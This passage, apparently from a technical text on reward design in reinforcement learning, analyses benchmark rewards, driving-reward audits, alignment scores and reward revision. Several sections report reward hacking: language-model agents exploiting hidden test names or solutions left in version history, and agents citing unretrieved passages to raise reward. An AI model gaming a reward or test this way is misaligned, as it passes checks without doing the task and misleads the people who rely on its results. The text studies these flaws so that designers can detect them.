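The 5 is a survival bonus, which the robot receives while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. The forward speed v is in metres per second, a is the list of motor commands, and F is the list of contact forces on the body. The last two terms are the control cost and the contact cost. Each of the 17 motor commands lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the control cost is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.4², or about 0.27 per step.

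An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. A humanoid that stands still throughout receives 5,000 from the survival bonus. It loses at most 272 to the control cost and a little more to the contact cost for touching the floor. The table compares this with other behaviours, leaving out the two costs.

| Behaviour | Distance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1 m/s for the whole episode | 15 m | 6,250 |
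| Stands still for the whole episode | 0 m | 5,000 |
| Runs at 4 m/s and falls after 500 steps | 30 m | 5,000 |
| Walks backwards at 1 m/s for the whole episode | −15 m | 3,750 |
| Walks at 1 m/s and falls after 500 steps | 7.5 m | 3,125 |

Each metre forward adds about 83 to the return, so standing still scores as much as moving forward 60 metres. Walking backwards for 15 seconds scores higher than walking forwards for 7.5 seconds and then falling.

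The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, *Walker2D* and *Half Cheetah* pages describe rewards built from the same terms, with very different default weights:

| Task | Survival bonus | Speed weight | Control weight | Contact weight | Highest control cost per step | Return for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.27 | about 5,000 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 4 | about 1,000 |
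| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.006 | about 1,000 |
| Half Cheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.6 | about 0 |

The control cost hardly matters in Walker2D, but in Ant, running every motor at full power cancels the reward for moving at 4 metres per second. An ant with uniformly random motor commands loses an average of 1.33 per step to the control cost, more than its survival bonus. Early in training, it can therefore raise its return by ending the episode, although moving less would raise it more. Half Cheetah needs no survival bonus because its episodes never end early.

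### Which terms belong to the task

If the task is to move forward, the speed term is part of the task. Adding up speed over equal time steps gives the distance travelled, which anyone can check on a recording.

The survival bonus is better treated as shaping. Sun and colleagues describe these tasks as moving forward as fast as possible without ever falling, but not falling is a condition on the whole run, and it doesn't imply that every upright step is worth 5. A robot can collect more of the bonus by standing still for longer, without moving forward.

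The control cost could be meant to save energy, but neither description of the task mentions energy. The Farama Foundation advises people who load a different robot model to start with a control weight of 0 and increase it as needed. Its own examples use weights of 0.001 and 0.05 for two four-legged robots in the Ant task, far below the default of 0.5. Some adjustment makes sense because the robots have different motors, but increasing a weight until the movement looks right is a way of tuning the reward rather than specifying the task. A multi-objective version on the Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid* page returns speed and control cost as two separate numbers and leaves the researcher to weigh them.

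### What changed between versions

Through version 4, Humanoid, Ant and Walker2D gave the survival bonus on every step, including the one on which the robot fell. Since version 5, released in October 2024, they give it only while the robot is within its permitted limits. With the default settings, a fall ends the episode immediately, so the correction removes only one bonus per episode. The Farama Foundation nonetheless reports that it makes learning faster. This may be because the old bonus came on the step the agent should learn to avoid, and an untrained robot falls often.

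Other changes also affect scores. A bug in version 4 of Humanoid made the contact cost zero at every step, and version 4 of Ant left that cost out by default. Walker2D's right foot had about half the friction of its left foot until version 5 made them equal. Towers and colleagues ask developers to raise a task's version number whenever they change how it behaves, so that researchers can tell the versions apart. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list no version of these robot tasks newer than version 5 up to April 2026. If a paper reports a return on "Humanoid" without the version number, readers can't be sure which reward the agent received.

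### Rewards between 0 and 1

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, introduced a rival set of simulated robot tasks with a uniform reward structure, intended to make learning curves interpretable and let researchers average scores across the suite. According to *dm_control* (2020), except in the LQR tasks, all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no state ends the episode. Episodes usually last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 (*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, 2023). A robot that falls stays on the floor and earns little, so the designer doesn't need to add a survival bonus to stop it from ending the episode.

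Most of the rewards use a function called *tolerance*, which is 1 when a measurement x lies within a desired range and falls as x moves away from it. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) describes a version that falls in a straight line:

$$\text{tolerance}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l \le x \le u \\ \max(0,\; 1 - d/m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here l and u are the ends of the range, d is the distance from x to the nearer end, and m is the margin over which the reward falls to zero. For the running cheetah, *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the desired range as 10 metres per second or more. With a margin of 10, a cheetah running at 5 metres per second is 5 short of the range and earns 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 per step, or 500 in an episode.

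The cap changes which behaviour is best. A cheetah that sprints at 20 metres per second for half the episode and rests for the other half covers as much ground as one that runs steadily at 10. Gymnasium's speed term gives both a total of 10,000, while the tolerance function gives the sprinter 500 and the steady runner 1,000. Both rankings are reasonable readings of "run fast".

The suite also combines terms differently. In the simplified form given in *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the walking reward multiplies a height term by a speed term. If the terms were added, a robot could make up for not moving by staying upright for a long time, but with the product it earns little unless it is both upright and moving. The cheetah's reward has no term for effort, so when Freitag and colleagues wanted efficient movement, they added an effort penalty to the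 suite's reward.

### Two Meta-World rewards and a misleading comparison

The choice of reward can also change which algorithm looks better. Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting an object in a given place. Its developers replaced the original rewards (V1) with new ones (V2) without clearly marking the change. When the arm succeeds in the pick-and-place task, the reward per step climbs to about 1,200 under V1 and to 10 under V2. Researchers then compared results from different versions as if the versions were equivalent.

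*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reran several algorithms with both rewards, ten times each. The table shows average success rates when one agent learns ten tasks together. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, one of the three algorithms.

| Algorithm | As published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
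| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published figures, MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 16.9 points, but the Soft Modularization figure came from V1 and the MOORE figure from V2. When both use V2, Soft Modularization leads by 1.7 points. With all 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 11.9 points similarly becomes a deficit of 0.5. McLean and colleagues used their own implementations, and their version of MOORE did somewhat worse than the one in the original paper. Even with MOORE's published 88.7%, though, its lead over Soft Modularization with V2 is only 3.8 points.

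All these numbers are success rates, which don't depend on the reward's scale, so the differences show that the reward changed what the agents learned. McLean and colleagues think V2 works better because its returns are on a similar scale in every task, which makes it easier for one network to estimate values for all of them. The effect also depends on the algorithm. MAML and RL² both learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with both rewards, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input.

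Their new release keeps both rewards as named options and does not add a third. They also advise researchers to rerun baseline algorithms instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

### High scores without walking

Success rates at least count something people recognize as the task. HumanoidBench, another set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, instead uses a dense reward as its score and counts a return of 700 out of 1,000 as success. Its walking reward multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at 1 metre per second and using little effort. Multiplying the terms removes most of the reward for merely standing, but the resulting reward still doesn't describe walking.

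*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how closely benchmark scores match human judgments of movement, using 67 walking and crawling policies trained on rewards written by language models. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural, scoring them 2 or less out of 5. To check whether the strange movement came only from the learning algorithm, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

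The ratings are weak evidence by themselves. Both raters were authors on the paper and knew its purpose, though not which method had produced each clip. They gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of their 73 ratings on this benchmark, so the low-scoring policies looked just as odd as the high-scoring ones. A walking benchmark also doesn't have to require a natural gait. The rocking policy is harder to dismiss, because its robot stays in place and so isn't walking.

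The way the reward counts speed may explain how rocking can score well. In Gymnasium, moving backwards gives a negative reward, so the rewards from rocking back and forth cancel out. A tolerance function never goes below zero. Suppose a robot's body moves forward at 1 metre per second for three steps and back at 3 metres per second on the fourth. It collects three quarters of the maximum speed reward but ends where it started. Limiting the reward to between 0 and 1 makes scores easier to compare but can let the agent undo its progress without a penalty.

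The same paper describes a more worrying case from Assistax, a benchmark for robots that care for people. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### The case for fixed rewards

Benchmark designers have good reasons to supply a dense reward and keep it fixed. If every researcher adjusted the reward, nobody could compare results, so *dm_control* says the Control Suite's tasks are not meant to be modified. A program can quickly compute the reward at every step, while people would need a lot of time to rate thousands of policies. Dense rewards also let researchers study an algorithm on tasks it might never learn from a sparse reward.

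One can also argue that the score doesn't need to describe walking. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* lists a reward threshold of 6,000 for Ant, a conventional mark for solving the task. An ant that stays up for the whole episode reaches it when its speed minus its penalties averages 5 per step. Nobody needs an ant that does exactly this, but if two algorithms train on the same version with the same budget, the one with the higher return is better at maximizing the reward function, whether or not that function describes walking.

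This defence works only for that narrow claim. It doesn't show that the robot walks better, that an algorithm will still outperform others under another reasonable reward, or that the same weights suit a real machine. The Farama Foundation describes the standard robot models, made around 2012, as unrealistic. A designer who borrows a benchmark's reward for a new robot can't defend the choice as convention either, because someone now wants the robot to do the task.

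### Before reporting return as success

A return of 6,000 on Humanoid could come from a slow walk that covers 12 metres without a fall. It could also come from a run at 4 metres per second that covers 36 metres and ends in a fall after 600 steps. To tell such cases apart, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Give the exact version of the task and every setting that differs from the default. Rerun the competing algorithms on that version.
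2. Measure the return of policies that do nothing useful, such as standing still or moving at random, and print it next to the agent's return.
3. Report the total for each reward term. Version 5 of the Gymnasium robots provides the terms separately at every step.
4. Report the outcome in ordinary units, such as metres travelled and the share of episodes that end in a fall. For Half Cheetah, Hopper and Swimmer, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* bases its scores on forward displacement instead of return.
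5. Watch recordings of the policies with the highest returns, from an angle that shows whether they do the task. For anything a camera can't show, such as the force on a patient's arm, log the measurement.
6. Try to write a simple policy that earns a high return without doing the task. If one exists, a high return alone isn't evidence of success.

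## Checking a reward function before trusting it

A designer can find many faults in a reward function with pencil and paper before training an agent on it. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to published rewards for autonomous driving. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

| | Check | Question for the designer | Failure means |
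|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee or good argument that this is harmless? | Fault |
| 2 | Preference order | When everyone agrees that one behaviour is better than another, does it have the lower return? | Fault |
| 3 | Risk tolerance | How often could a risky behaviour fail and still score as well as doing nothing? Would people reject that rate? | Fault |
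| 4 | Learnable loopholes | Does a trained agent keep doing something unwanted because it earns more return that way? | Fault |
| 5 | Missing outcomes | Does something people care about have no term in the reward? | Warning |
| 6 | Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Warning |
| 7 | Trial and error | Did someone adjust the reward until the agent performed well? | Warning |
| 8 | Incomplete description | Is the reward, discount factor, ending rule or step length missing from the written account? | Warning |

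The designer looks for shaping by checking the reward term by term. Even a seemingly harmless penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The usual remedy is to put such terms in a separate shaping function.

The check for loopholes needs a trained agent, so it comes after the first round of training. The designer estimates the return of a recorded run that contains the unwanted behaviour, then changes the run as little as possible to remove that behaviour and estimates the return again. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

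An outcome with no term in the reward doesn't affect the score. The parcel robot's reward counts deliveries, minutes and collisions, so a robot that blocks a fire exit during its trip scores the same as one that keeps clear. Redundant terms count an outcome more than once. If a car's reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it penalizes collision damage to the car twice. The designer can't delete either penalty, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair penalty covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into parts and removing the part for repairs.

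Trial and error is a warning sign mainly because the reward may end up suiting only the algorithm used to tune it.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox knows of no more powerful way to find misalignment than comparing preference orders. Suppose a car gets +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for a crash. If it crashes after four stretches, its return is

$$1 + 1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 3$$

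A car that stays parked gets 0. Presumably everyone affected would rather leave the car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, so the reward is faulty.

For this drive, any crash penalty above 4 would correct the order. But a car that crashes after 40 stretches has already earned 40, so the penalty would have to be above 40. If the reward for progress has no limit, no fixed penalty can give the right order for trips of every length.

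A driving reward can be based on the proportion of the route covered, which adds up to 1 for any completed trip. Knox and colleagues found a fault in this measure by comparing two taxi services. One drops every passenger halfway, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half the route on average, so they score the same, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels. They don't offer a finished replacement, because the value of being dropped off partway depends on what the passenger planned to do. Someone who urgently needs medicine loses more than someone who wants a snack.

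If a reward function gives a lower return to the behaviour people prefer, even in a single comparison, it has a fault. That comparison doesn't measure how serious the fault is, though the fault is more worrying when the preference is strong.

### Turning a reward into kilometres per collision

A reward can put success, inaction and failure in the right order and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, the designer finds the *indifference point*, the chance of success p at which taking the risk has the same expected return as doing nothing:

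$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With the earlier driving returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, the equation becomes

$$0 = 10p - 50(1 - p)$$

so 60p = 50, and p is 5/6. The reward therefore ranks driving above staying parked whenever the car completes more than five trips for each crash.

Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance that people can compare with real driving:

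$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1 - p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip driven before the crash. For a 10-kilometre trip, the result is (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 kilometres per collision, so a car that crashed every 60 kilometres would score better than one that stayed parked.

The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable collision rate. Knox and colleagues compare rewards with rough estimates of collision rates for American drivers, based on collisions reported to the police. By their figures, a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 kilometres per collision and a sober one about 75,000. If a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10 and staying parked earns 0, a crash would need a return of about −2,000 to match the drunk teenager and −75,000 to match the sober one,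 which is a larger penalty than most designers would guess.

The calculation should use the rewards that the algorithm receives. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination, used with an algorithm that clips rewards. If the algorithm clips them to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1. If staying parked scores 0, driving then scores better on average whenever it succeeds more than half the time.

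If success scores better than doing nothing, then for any finite penalty on failure there is some probability of success at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against relying only on large negative rewards to rule out treatments that a patient must never receive, because an optimizer can accept the penalty when other gains outweigh it. A hard limit on the available actions avoids this.

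### What the driving audit found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. Of the 19 rewards, 13 clearly included shaping and another two arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for straying from the centre of the lane, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on.

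For nine of the ten papers, they could estimate the returns for crashing halfway and for staying parked. In the tenth, a collision appeared impossible. Crashing had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions. The table shows rounded returns for six of the nine.

| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, rewarded by distance | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
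| Town driving, rewarded by speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway driving | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Three of these rewards have the same collision penalty of 10, but only the one for crossing an intersection scores a crash lower than staying parked. The size of a penalty means little until the designer compares it with everything else the car can earn. In the speed-based town task, a car driving at 60 kilometres per hour earns a reward of 60 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the collision penalty of 100 in about a sixth of a second.

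The last two rewards in the table passed the preference test but failed the test of risk tolerance. The indifference point was about 0.11 kilometres per collision for the intersection and 1.02 for the crowd. Even the stricter crowd reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The threshold is this low despite the large crash penalty because each trip is only 40 metres long, so the 25 successful trips needed to outweigh one crash add up to only a kilometre. (The paper's appendix lists the return for this crash as −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which matches the published result of 1.02.) None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the estimate for the drunk teenager.

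These results depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, assumed a one-kilometre trip when a paper gave no length, and generally set positive terms to their best plausible values, which makes a drive look better up to the point of a crash. For the crowd task, they assumed that a parked car would lose reward for 120 seconds. At 60 seconds, the indifference point would rise to about 3.2 kilometres. The human estimates also omit collisions that nobody reported to the police. But the gaps are so large that reasonable changes to these assumptions are unlikely to close them.

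One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash above staying parked came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of road safety. Nobody gets hurt in the game, and a parked car can't win a race. Without that reward, six of the remaining eight still ranked the crash higher.

Warning signs were also common. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers described its task completely. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only three reported the return their policies earned. Without the return, readers can't easily tell whether a car crashed because the algorithm learned badly or because the reward favoured driving that way.

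Later reviews suggest that similar terms are still common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards often formulated their aims inadequately, and called for a framework to validate them. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the safety term is usually just a penalty at the moment of collision, and that only a few studies also penalize near misses. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists deviation from the lane centre among the most frequently used terms. Knowing which terms a reward includes doesn't tell us their relative weights, so someone would have to repeat the calculations for newer rewards to find out whether they rank a crash correctly.

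### Whether a large penalty stops the car from driving

The main objection to the test of risk tolerance is that a penalty strict enough for a real road may teach an untrained car not to move, the same problem the parcel robot faced earlier. On this view, the reward has to be lenient while the car gathers experience.

Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty mild enough for a beginner is too mild for a better driver. They would keep the task reward unchanged and help the beginner by adding temporary shaping or starting it from a competent policy.

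The reply explains how to keep the task reward strict, but not whether an agent can then learn from it. Knox and colleagues listed a practical demonstration as future work. In earlier work by Freitag and colleagues, delaying the penalties helped robot arms when the penalties were weighted moderately, but not when they were weighted heavily. A designer whose reward passes the checks may still have to work hard to make it learnable.

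### Scoring many comparisons at once

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced with the grid example, combines many comparisons into one score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the reward ranks every pair of behaviours as the person does.

Muslimani and colleagues apply this measure to the same driving example, which has four options: a safe trip, staying parked, a certain crash and the risky policy that crashes one time in ten. The reward ranks five of the six pairs as a sensible person would, but wrongly ranks the risky policy above staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

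A reward function can get a perfect score and still have a serious fault. If the crash has a return of −91, the risky policy's expected return is 9 − 9.1 = −0.1, just below that of staying parked, so the score rises to 1. But the indifference point for a 10-kilometre trip is still only 96 kilometres per collision. The score covers only the comparisons in the sample and weights them equally, however much is at stake. A designer who cares about rare disasters needs to include policies with realistic failure rates, such as one collision in 10,000 trips.

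Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and the task has no time horizon. Under these conditions, shaping changes every expected return by the same amount. The score can change with short recordings, because the total also includes the discounted potential of the last state, which may differ between recordings. Scoring the task reward without the shaping is therefore safer.

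The recordings also need to be varied. If they all show similar behaviour, the score can miss faults that appear only in other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues collect recordings from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small version of the Hungry-Thirsty task, scores from 12 recordings closely matched scores from 1,200, though a more complicated task may need more.

In the same task, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions. They were correct 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% when they also saw the scores. The ranking attributed to the expert came from the task metric, so it had none of the mistakes a real person might make.

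*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers played the domain expert and ranked 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of the pairs. All participants saw the return of each clip in their pairs, updated whenever they changed a weight, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward, with five runs per reward.

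| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average rate of landing on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants' workload was about 30% lower with the coefficient. The difference in landing rates was statistically significant but comes from very few people. Without the coefficient, one participant's reward led to a 99% success rate and the other four led to 0%. With it, three rewards reached at least 99% and the rest ranged from 0% to 60%.

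In this small sample, a low score was a good reason to reject a reward, but a high score didn't guarantee success. All four rewards that scored 0.61 or lower failed completely. Of the seven that scored higher, four succeeded at least 99% of the time, but the other three succeeded 60%, 17% and 0% of the time.

One reward scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and succeeded every time. Both had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely. The one that failed also penalized engine use and penalized tilting ten times as heavily, which may have made the task harder to learn. Another participant rewarded only safe landings. That reward scored 0.73 but led to success just 17% of the time, probably because the agents seldom landed by chance.

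If a designer adjusts the weights until the score rises, the reward may fit the chosen comparisons and little else. It helps to reserve some comparisons for the final check. Before training a language model, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) tested whether its reward ranked the ideal response above worse ones in examples that had not been used to fit the weights. Adding scores based on explicit rules greatly reduced ranking mistakes.

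### Editing a record to test the reward

A designer can also create the comparisons by editing recorded behaviour. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that search a collection of documents and answer questions with citations. The reward scored the quality of the answer and its evidence, with penalties for the resources used in searching and for several kinds of cheating.

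In one test of a reward function, records of a model's searches and answers were edited to break one rule at a time. One edit deleted the searches but kept the answer. Another replaced a citation with one to a passage that didn't exist. A third cited a real passage that the model had never retrieved. An edit counted as a successful attack if the edited record received at least as high a reward as the original.

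The first two edits never succeeded on 593 questions. Liu and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the true rate is zero. They report an upper limit with 95% confidence,

$$1 - 0.05^{1/593} \approx 0.5\%$$

which is close to the 3/n rule for successes described earlier. The third edit succeeded on 6.7% of the questions when they tried up to eight replacement passages and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward already included a small penalty for this kind of citation, about 0.08. Adding another 1.2 stopped all the attacks, while adding half as much left 3.2% of them working.

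They also tried a larger set of penalties, and 3.4% of the attacks succeeded again. One of the new penalties applied when a citation wasn't on the benchmark's list of supporting passages. Some of the original answers incurred this penalty, but their edited versions didn't. One edited answer had scored 0.39 less than the original, but avoiding the penalty gained it 0.8 relative to the original, putting it 0.41 ahead. Adding a penalty can therefore undo an earlier repair, so the designer should repeat the comparisons after every change.

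Liu and colleagues then trained one model on the original reward and another on the version with the extra penalty of 1.2, which had corrected the ranking. The second model's citations were somewhat more accurate, but it cited unretrieved passages no less often. Only 18 of its 58,368 training records included this behaviour, so the penalty gave the model very little to learn from.

### What chosen behaviours can't reveal

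These tests cover only behaviour that someone recorded or imagined. Training can lead an agent to behaviour that nobody thought to include, especially when the recordings come from less capable agents.

Some faults are also outside the reward formula, in the program that measures success. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training language-model agents, describes checks of the training environments before the run began, but says the "real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents were trying to maximize the reward. The researchers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. One programming environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. Comparing a correct solution with a wrong one wouldn't have exposed either problem, because the reward would have ranked the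 two correctly.

Such faults appear to be common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an audit that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents, and another that found ways to exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks. In the first audit, researchers built working programs that passed tasks without solving them. Trying to cheat the reward like this can find problems that ranking ordinary behaviour would miss, though it still depends on which cheats the tester thinks to try.

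The person who ranks the behaviour can also miss something. The Lunar Lander expert saw only video, without any measurements. Someone who judged the itch-scratching robot from the previous section by video alone might not have noticed how hard it pressed on the patient's arm. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person wants.

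Finally, a reward can pass every comparison and still be sensitive to small changes in its weights. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends making a test of this sensitivity a main part of any study. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, the specification has a problem, and researchers shouldn't simply pick the policy they like best. The test takes several training runs, and the designer should also repeat the training with the reward unchanged, because chance alone can produce different policies.

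## Revising the reward after watching the trained agent

A reward that passes every check on paper can still produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. The usual response is to watch the trained agent, change the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

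People also revise rewards when they have little need to. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent for the Hungry-Thirsty task. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward given only for eating, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people tried just one.

Half the participants pointed out a specific error at least once before changing their reward. But 83% chose values by asking how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for each step when the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for each step when it was hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water drinking is thirsty on about one step in ten, so it averages roughly 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. Under this participant's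 reward, the best policy was to drink forever and never eat.

### The best score is usually too high

This outer loop is itself an optimization. Its variable is the reward function, and its objective is the designer's judgement of the trained policy. Suppose the designer tries n rewards and trains one agent on each. The score for reward i is

$$S_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where μᵢ is the average quality of policies trained on that reward and εᵢ is the luck of this particular run. The luck comes from the network's random starting weights, the agent's exploration and the choice of test episodes. The designer keeps the reward with the highest score, which tends to be one that had good luck, so its score overstates its quality.

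If ten rewards are equally good and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best score is on average 1.54σ too high. With four rewards, about the number that Booth's participants tried, the best score is on average 1.03σ too high. For example, if every reward gives an average success rate of 50% and σ is 10 percentage points, the best of ten will score about 65% on average. Training again on the same reward will give 50% on average.

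Real rewards differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If their true qualities are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

where c₁₀ is 1.54. Averaging k training runs per reward divides σ by √k. The table shows the effect for ten rewards when σ and τ are both 10 points and the average success rate is 50%.

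| Runs per reward | Total runs | Winner's score | Winner's true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 64% |

With more training runs for each reward, the designer overstates the winner's quality less and usually picks a better reward. Retraining only the winner with five new random seeds, and reporting the average of those runs, takes less compute. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, but the designer still can't tell whether a rejected reward was better. Running more test episodes on the original policy helps less, because the score still depends on the luck of one training run.

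The chosen reward may also suit only the algorithm and settings used while revising it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. If so, designers choose a reward by its effect on short training runs and then use it for a long one.

### A patch removes only the failures someone has seen

When a designer sees unwanted behaviour, they change the reward so that this behaviour scores lower. Other unwanted behaviours may still score well, and the next agent may find one of them. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that trial and error had probably removed them before publication. The absence of obvious failures is therefore weak evidence that a reward has no subtle ones.

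Popov and colleagues (2017) documented several versions of one reward in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The task reward was 1 for every step on which the bricks were stacked. They trained ten agents on each version.

| Reward | Result when both bricks started on the table |
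|---|---|
| 1 while stacked | No progress |
| Also 0.25 while the brick is lifted | Learned to grasp, but slowly |
| Also 0.125 while the hand is at the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also graded rewards for approaching the brick and carrying it to the other | Learned to stack |

The agent receives the reward only for the furthest stage it has reached, so the final version is

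$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,s_2 & \text{if the brick is lifted} \\ 0.125 & \text{if the hand is at the brick} \\ 0.125\,s_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s₁ measures how close the hand is to the brick, and s₂ measures how close the brick is to its place on the other brick. Both have the form 1 − tanh²(wd), which is 1 at distance d = 0 and falls towards 0 as d grows.

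Popov and colleagues describe three failures they met while designing these terms. In one, the arm learned to hold the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. In another, it flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. They say a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. The published test for stacking checks the upper brick's position but not which way up it is, so whether it would accept an upside-down brick depends on how much error in position it allows.

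In the third failure, the arm wouldn't stack the brick because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain, and letting go means 10 steps without reward. Holding the brick in the air earns 25, a successful attempt to stack earns 90, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. The graded reward for carrying the brick helps the arm find the right place, but it also gives up to 0.5 per step for holding the brick there. At that rate, an attempt must succeed more than 56% of the time to be worthwhile. A patch for one stage of the task can therefore make the next stage harder to learn. Stacking is still the best policy for a skilled arm, so the problem is that the arm has trouble learning to stack under this reward.

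The researchers also trained agents to do the task without any of these terms. They ran a trained controller for a random number of steps and then let the new agent take over, so some episodes began close to success. With the plain reward of 1 for stacking, every agent learned the task within a million steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the hand was not enough. The method requires a person or controller that can already do at least part of the task, but it avoids having to find and repair faults in a shaped reward.

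### When the learner improves

A patched reward may work only because the current agent isn't good enough to exploit its remaining flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, trained agents with networks of different sizes on each one, and measured how the agents did on a separate "true" reward.

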